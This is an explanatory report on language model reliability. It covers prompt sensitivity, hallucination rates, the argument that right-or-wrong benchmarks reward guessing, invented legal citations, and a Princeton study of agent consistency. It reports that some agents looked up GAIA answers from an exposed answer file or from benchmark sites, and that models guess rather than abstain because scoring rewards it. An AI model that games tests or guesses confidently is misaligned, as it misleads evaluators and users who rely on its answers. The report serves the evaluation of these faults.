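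The training brought equivalent prompts closer together. The gap between the similarity of equivalent prompts and that of prompts for different questions rose from 0.21 to 0.61 in Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 in Qwen. But the variance of the answers stayed the same or got slightly worse, and Qwen's average score fell by 4.4 points. If the distance between equivalent prompts were the main cause of sensitivity, the training should have reduced it. The result isn't conclusive, because CoIN compares only the direction of the hidden states, and in only one layer.

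Simply adding phrasings to the training data worked better. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared methods of this kind on the same four models, without gradient merging. For the small Llama model, training on all phrasings in shuffled order raised the average score from 0.479 to 0.531 and the score under the worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.310. Training for five times as long on one phrasing raised the average only to 0.494, so most of the gain came from the variety of phrasings. CoIN rarely did better than training on shuffled phrasings, and neither did PPCL, which penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under different phrasings.

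Sadrieh and Štefánik favour using one phrasing per batch of examples, while the thesis favours shuffling. Using several phrasings seems to matter more than their order.

Large gaps remained after all of these methods. In the thesis, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method. After shuffled training, the larger Qwen model had a gap of 28 points under Rouge-L but only 7 when the scoring compared the probabilities of the listed options.

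All this training evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with short answers. The models also started as base models, without the further training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much the same methods would improve a current commercial model.

### Remedies at the point of use

Sadrieh's review of earlier work describes three approaches that change what a firm sends to a model or what it does with the answers. A firm that rents a commercial model can use these, but it usually can't change how the developer combines gradients.

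The first corrects a model's bias towards particular answers. Researchers call it calibration, although it differs from the match between confidence and accuracy described earlier. In one version, the software sends a request with no content, such as "N/A", checks which answer the model favours, and adjusts later probabilities to remove that bias. This suits decisions with a fixed set of answers, such as approving or refusing a refund, but requires access to the model's probabilities.

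Prompt search tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the one that scores best. It can remove a phrasing that fails on most questions. It is less useful when the best phrasing depends on the question. The firm also has to repeat the search when the task changes.

Voting means giving the model the same case in several phrasings and taking the most common answer. It helps with cases the model already gets right under most phrasings, and can make results worse on the others. If each of five phrasings produces the right answer 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. If each does so 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. On Sadrieh's six difficult questions, a vote over all seven phrasings would have got two right, while a single phrasing got 2.9 right on average.

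Firms can also put solved examples in the prompt. With four examples, an untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.660 in Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, close to the 0.673 of the best trained version. The other three models did much worse than their trained versions. The examples came from the same datasets as the questions, which favoured this approach.

| Remedy | Cost of setting it up | Added cost per request |
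|---|---|---|
| Correcting answer bias | Estimating the bias for each task | Very little |
| Prompt search | Many test runs for each task | None, unless the chosen prompt is longer |
| Solved examples | Finding suitable examples | A longer prompt |
| Voting over five phrasings | Writing the phrasings | Four extra model calls |
| Training on several phrasings | Training data and a training run | None |
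| Gradient merging | The same, plus memory for a separate gradient per phrasing | None |

Training becomes more attractive as the number of requests grows, because the firm pays for it once, while the cost of voting on each request stays the same. At the invented price of $0.50 per request in the earlier refund example, asking in five phrasings would cost $2.50, the same as one $0.50 answer plus a $2 human review.

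A simpler option is to ask the model each question in two phrasings and send the case to a person when the answers differ. This would have flagged all four questions in the table, but it would have missed the question about the engaged couple after training with Prompt-TIES, because the model then gave the same wrong answer every time.

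## How often models invent facts, and why

A model has no single hallucination rate that an employer can look up to learn how often it gives false answers. On one benchmark, the published rate is 4% for one recent model and was 81% for another a year earlier. The rate depends on what the model had to do, what it was allowed to look up and which questions the researchers included in the denominator.

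### What a hallucination rate counts

In a *closed-book* test, the model answers from what it learned in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which asks short questions with one indisputable answer and marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers picked questions that were hard for GPT-4, so the scores don't show how well models answer everyday questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer than 40% of the 4,326 questions right, though those results are now out of date.

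Other tests supply a document and check whether the reply stays within it. One of these, FACTS Grounding, is described in *Thomson* (2026). It has 860 requests with up to 32,000 tokens of medical, legal, financial, retail or technical material, and three models judge the replies. Such tests penalize true statements that the document doesn't support, but not falsehoods copied from it. For a refund desk that puts its policy in the prompt, this kind of test is more relevant than a closed-book quiz.

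When a model does research with search tools, it can also go wrong by finding the wrong document or misreading the right one.

Even in closed-book work, a model's accuracy on short questions doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in longer writing. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone and then get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also tended to make the next more likely.

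The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its error rate is 10% of all questions, 14% of the questions it answered, and 25% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. People have used all three as hallucination rates.

### Why training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, traces such answers to two stages of training.

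In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if everything in the text is true. Their proof links writing to judging whether a given statement is valid.

Any model can act as such a judge. If there are |E| possible false statements, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the statements it has to judge are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. It can make two kinds of mistake:

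- It may accept a share q of the false statements. There are q|E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes them at least a share q of the time.
- It may reject valid statements that make up a share m of the real text. If the model's probabilities match the text overall, statements below the threshold still get about m of the total. The valid ones can absorb very little of that, so nearly all of it goes to false statements.

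The model therefore writes false statements at a rate of at least about q + m. The judge's own error rate is the average of q and m, so the model's is at least about twice as high:

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text at the threshold, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly, so its δ would be large.

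The judge does worst on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The paper estimates that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many the text left out, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. This idea goes back to Alan Turing.

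The full bound subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term takes about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million examples, and about 1.5 with 100 million.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

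### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of them right and scores 73, but also makes 27 false statements. A developer who chooses between them by score will pick the one that guesses.

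The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected gain from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points on average. At 90% the expected gain is zero, and at 80% the model loses one point on average. The guessing model from the example would score 73 − 27 × 9 = −170, while the other model would keep its 70 points.

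A firm can calculate its threshold from its costs. In the invented refund figures used earlier, a clerk costs $5 per request and a missed error costs $50. Ignoring the clerk's own mistakes, letting the agent decide is cheaper when (1 − p) × $50 is less than $5, or p is above 90%. If a missed error costs $500, the threshold rises to 99%.

Specialized hallucination tests with penalties already exist, but Kalai and colleagues want the thresholds in the mainstream benchmarks, because developers compete on those. They also want each question to state its threshold. Otherwise a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does reflect different assumptions about the threshold, and neither can be best for every use.

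### Current models when errors cost points

SimpleQA records when a model declines to answer, but its usual summary score, F1, still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. One more guess raises it, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong labels, repetition and too many questions on some topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F1 score of 55.6, so guessing would have helped it whenever it had more than about a 28% chance of being right.

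Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a stricter test called AA-Omniscience. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the benchmark began with 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Its *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, each wrong answer carries a penalty of one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

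When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. An easier test can't explain the rise, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

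The table breaks down four models' results. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the shares of right and wrong answers are both calculated from its net score and published hallucination rate. The figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

| Model and benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
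|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (earlier version) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

In Artificial Analysis' earlier results, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 attempted nearly every question, while the Gemini model abstained or was only partly right on almost a quarter of them.

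The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both got about 22% of their questions wrong, but Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher rate because it answered more questions correctly, leaving a smaller total to divide by.

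A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In another earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but this very small model probably abstained on most of the test. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4%. It is outside the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon scores higher if each one cancels out a correct answer. Fable comes out ahead only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With the 9-point penalty for a 90% threshold, the same answers would give Carbon between 15 and 20 points and Fable about −130. Either model might abstain more if the prompt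 announced the penalty, so these scores are not predictions of how they would do under that rule.

### Objections to the explanation

The differences between models are a problem for part of Kalai and colleagues' account. All the large developers face much the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet one current model gets 5% of these questions wrong and another gets 22%, so the benchmarks evidently don't force a developer to release a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues support this part of their account with a survey of benchmarks and an argument about how to maximise a test score. They didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, so the incentive to guess is plausible but its size is unknown.

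The mathematical result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies to models straight after pretraining. Commercial assistants go through further training that can make them abstain. In the paper's own example, a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The 20% estimate for birthdays therefore doesn't predict how often a commercial assistant will invent them.

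*Innovation* (2026) identifies a problem in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. That framework defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid and false ones at the outset. However, it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one with ten, and it gives every error the same weight, although an employer would care much more about a wrong drug dose than a wrong middle name.

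The proposed remedy works only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. An agent would have to estimate the chance that a whole piece of work is correct, which is probably harder than doing so for one multiple-choice answer.

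Search helps when a document contains the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

### Commercial legal research tools

Legal research is a good test of how much search helps, because some companies marketed it as a way to stop models from inventing facts. Their tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to base its answer on. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed that its assistant, CoCounsel, did not make up facts.

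In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on one LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. The team, mostly at Stanford University, registered its 202 questions in advance so that it couldn't choose them based on the results. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

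The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. A grader who hadn't seen the first marks agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48. The table's first four columns use figures from the published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025). The last column leaves out refusals and answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Refused or gave no sources | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
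|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 33% | 26% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | 64% | 47% |

Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were faulty. Westlaw's high rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that can be wrong.

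All three tools did better than GPT-4 without a database, but their remaining errors were often harder to spot than an invented case. One Lexis+ AI answer linked to a real case but relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has overruled. A search for similar text can easily return overruled law on the right topic, because a decision's words don't change when it is overruled. To catch this, a lawyer has to read the source and check whether it still applies.

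The LexisNexis slogan was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Thomson Reuters was less consistent about what it promised. One executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for any plausible but false response. The company gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool shortly after they published their first results, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The 33% figure comes from the repeat study that followed.

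These results date from spring 2024 and are too old to describe current products. They don't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's August 2025 CoCounsel release, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that in a later study by the testing company Vals AI, legal and general AI tools were at least as accurate as lawyers on research questions. Comparing the tools with lawyers is more useful to an employer than comparing them with GPT-4, though lawyers and software with similar accuracy may still make different kinds of mistakes.

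The newer tools have not ended the problem. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October in which someone admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither case shows how often the tools fail.

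### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about such filings. It had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin listed 1,398 in May 2026, and Vaquill, a legal software company, reports a total of 2,184 as of 10 October.

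The number of cases roughly tripled in less than ten months, but that doesn't mean models became three times as likely to invent a case. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes only matters in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so citations that nobody noticed were false are missing. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert to false citations.

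The database also leaves out filings that people prepared with AI and got right, and the number of those is probably growing quickly. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the use of AI in filings had grown fourfold over those ten months, a tripling of cases would mean that the risk per filing had fallen. The count is a particularly poor guide to the risk at law firms, because people without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

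A controlled experiment avoids these problems. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. They looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced, and counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, a model might cite volume 995, page 348 of a series of law reports under the wrong case name. Page numbers, like birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to predict them.

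The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The share fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.23% rate and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. The experiment doesn't cover 2026 models or real cases cited for claims they don't support.

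Checking citations has also become more work, because the newer models put more of them in each document than GPT-3.5 did and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in old appeal briefs and added false case summaries written by models. A GPT-5 agent with access to legal search found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

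Human review doesn't always happen either. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's order that referred to a decision and people that didn't exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge's court had issued the draft. In October 2026 a US appeals court took the case away from the judge.

*From Hallucination To Sanctions* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Looking up all 60 would have taken five hours at five minutes each. He filed more false citations after the judge questioned the first ones, so his client lost the case by default and he had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

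## The Princeton study of reliability in fifteen models

Most of the experiments described so far measured one fault at a time, and most used questions with short answers. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied agents that use tools, and measured repeatability, sensitivity to wording and confidence together. They also tested how agents cope with technical failures and how much harm their mistakes do. The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and include GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. The researchers conclude that agents became much more accurate over those 24 months but only slightly more reliable.

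### Four dimensions of reliability

The authors took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where a failure can kill people. Four concerns recur in those fields:

- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: it keeps working when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
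- *Safety*: its mistakes do limited harm.

The study has 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The most important one for consistency is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the task scores:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a p of 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. Succeeding in three of five gives 0.04, and an even split would give zero. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

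An agent that fails every time gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, so this score has to be read alongside accuracy. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate agent completes 79.2% of tasks and the least accurate completes 12.9%, yet both have a consistency score of 0.84.

The formula changed after the first version of the paper. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all end the same way. The 30% to 75% range in the study's first announcement comes from that stricter formula and isn't comparable with the current scores.

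*Prompt robustness* is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 51%, the score is 0.85. The study uses the same ratio for tool failures and changes in data format.

To measure predictability, the Princeton researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always says "70" is perfectly calibrated, but a firm can't use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

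For safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for broken rules and rates how serious they are. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. An overall score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an 89% chance of working.

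### The tasks and the disturbances

The part of GAIA used in the study has 165 questions. Each has a short, checkable answer, but finding it can take web searches, calculations, or reading a spreadsheet or an image. The easiest questions need one or two steps and the hardest need six or more.

The study used the airline tasks from τ-bench, which have the same format and scoring as the retail tasks described earlier. In one, the customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. The agent has to find and book a flight that fits.

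Both benchmarks had faults that could distort a reliability score. Cuadron and three co-authors had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong expected outcomes and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. In results from the first version of the study, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting completed 51.6% of all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% of the 26 that were kept, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

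Its calibration score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not improve reliably across the agents, which makes sense because a wrong key tends to result in the same verdict every time.

On GAIA, the agents could sometimes look up the answers. The software gave them access to a folder containing the answer file, and some went straight to websites that host the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes before the final version. They also fixed a fault that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

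According to the paper, each agent did every task five times with the same instructions and five times with different paraphrases. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it. They note that a firm may need a higher setting for the best accuracy and would then probably see more variation.

In another set of runs, each call an agent made to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. A further set changed the format of the data, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

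### Results by dimension

The 15 agents' average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA.

The accuracy and reliability ranges are hard to compare because reliability scores start high. The agent with 16.7% accuracy still scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because it fails so consistently. The best agent falls 0.13 short of perfect reliability, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. Its failure rate is 20%, about a quarter of the worst agent's 83%. Reliability does lag behind accuracy on this comparison, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

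The table compares GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with GPT-5.5, released four months later. GPT-5.2 was tested without extended reasoning. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2's GAIA figures are calculated from its τ-bench scores and its averages over both benchmarks.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
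|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 completed almost twice as many tasks as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. With five runs per task, its consistency score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same task end differently 25% of the time (0.625 × (1 − 0.60)). GPT-5.5 completes a GAIA task about 63% of the time on one attempt, so it succeeds on both of two attempts about 50% of the time.

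Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used for the same task also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs can differ more.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2. A firm that wants an agent to handle the clear cases and hand off the doubtful ones needs discrimination more than calibration. The firm can correct for a model that is always 15 points too confident, but it can't fix confidence scores that poorly separate likely successes from likely failures.

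The paper reports that on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident cases raised accuracy modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 and not for the other models. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72 suggests that its ranking of cases by confidence is also of some use, but its actual confidence figures add very little. The study's combined measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, while an agent with the same accuracy that gave its confidence as 79.5% after every task would have scored 0.837.

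Tool faults had little effect on nearly all the agents. On GAIA, all 15 agents except GPT-5.2 kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Paraphrasing the prompts hurt performance more, and prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. On τ-bench, paraphrasing usually had little effect on the recent models. According to the paper, this is because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid actions, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start with a different web search and diverge further at each step.

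The most recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule in about 6% of its attempts, which is a high rate for a refund desk with no human oversight. However, a single model judged whether rules were broken, and the study lists the reliability of its judgements as a limitation.

### What 26 tasks can show

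Each of the 26 airline tasks makes up almost 4% of the score. The published τ-bench figures also seem to come from fewer than the five runs the paper describes. Five runs would give 130 attempts, but GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% isn't possible with that number, because 103 successes would give 79.2% and 104 would give 80.0%. Three runs would match the published figure, since 62 successes in 78 attempts is 79.5%.

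The consistency scores also fit three runs. GPT-5.5's score, 0.829 before rounding, matches mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 matches mixed results on six. If that is right, the two models' outcome consistency on τ-bench differs by only one task. GPT-5.2's accuracy on GAIA does fit five runs, so the shortfall in runs may affect only τ-bench.

GPT-5.2's prompt robustness score of 0.87 on τ-bench corresponds to 41 successes in 78 attempts with paraphrased instructions, compared with 47 in 78 with the original ones. Judging by how much its results varied under identical instructions, two such sets of attempts would typically differ by about three successes even if the wording stayed the same, and a drop of six or more would happen by chance roughly one time in 20. The drop probably reflects some sensitivity to wording, but it is weak evidence on its own.

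The evidence that paraphrasing still lowers a recent agent's accuracy comes mainly from GAIA, which gives much firmer results because it has more than six times as many tasks. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on GAIA by about nine percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about six. Repeating the test with unchanged instructions would typically shift the result by only one or two points.

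GAIA and airline bookings are also a narrow sample of office work, and the researchers ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. The same model could score differently with a scaffold that checked each answer before submitting it or made the agent write a plan first. Firms that buy an agent get the model and scaffold together, so these results don't transfer directly to commercial products such as Claude Code, which the researchers plan to test.

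### Problems with the paraphrase and fault scores

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and had instructions to imitate how people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small typos. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase reads, "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Such paraphrases are closer to customers' messages than the tidy ones in most of the earlier experiments. They also combine rewording with typos, which Romanou and colleagues tested separately, finding that typos usually did more harm. Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in the Princeton study may therefore be due to typos rather than rewording.

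The paper describes automatic checks for stray formatting and very short texts, but doesn't mention anyone checking that the meaning stayed the same. Another paraphrase of the same question begins, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris, so the first part of the agent's task is already done. A paraphrase can also leave out a detail that the agent needs. GAIA also requires answers to match the reference almost exactly, so some drops in score may come from the form of the answer, as they did in the question benchmarks.

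Gains and losses on individual tasks can also cancel out in the ratio, as they can in average accuracy on the question benchmarks. GPT-5.5's score of 1.00 on τ-bench means its accuracy was at least as high after paraphrasing as before, but it doesn't show how many task results changed.

The cap at 1 can also make a model look more sensitive than it is. Even if wording had no effect, chance would push accuracy under paraphrase slightly above or below the baseline. The cap lowers ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, which reduces the average. With as much random variation as GPT-5.2 showed on τ-bench, a model unaffected by wording would score about 0.97 on average. Repeating the baseline runs and calculating the same ratio for them would show how much of any shortfall is noise.

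The fault test was probably easier than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the procedure in the appendix, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports the fault. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. If a task takes ten calls, the agent would see no fault in about four runs out of five.

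The faults in the Princeton test were random and temporary, so trying again was usually enough. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional errors, but not what happens when a company's booking system is down for an hour. They are also hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, whose agents often failed to recover after an error message or an unsuccessful search. An agent whose search finds nothing because it has misunderstood the request has to change its approach rather than just try again.

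### Whether better models will make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability wouldn't need separate attention in a perfect model, because a model that always succeeds is also consistent and can be fully confident. They argue that this is of little practical use, since current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, like the two refund agents described earlier.

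The sceptic has a stronger case on consistency than this reply allows, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², however its failures are distributed over the tasks. At 80% accuracy, that minimum is only 0.36. At 95% it is 0.81, close to GPT-5.5's current score on τ-bench, and at 99% it is 0.96. Improving accuracy would therefore be largely enough to make an agent's outcomes consistent, well before it became perfect.

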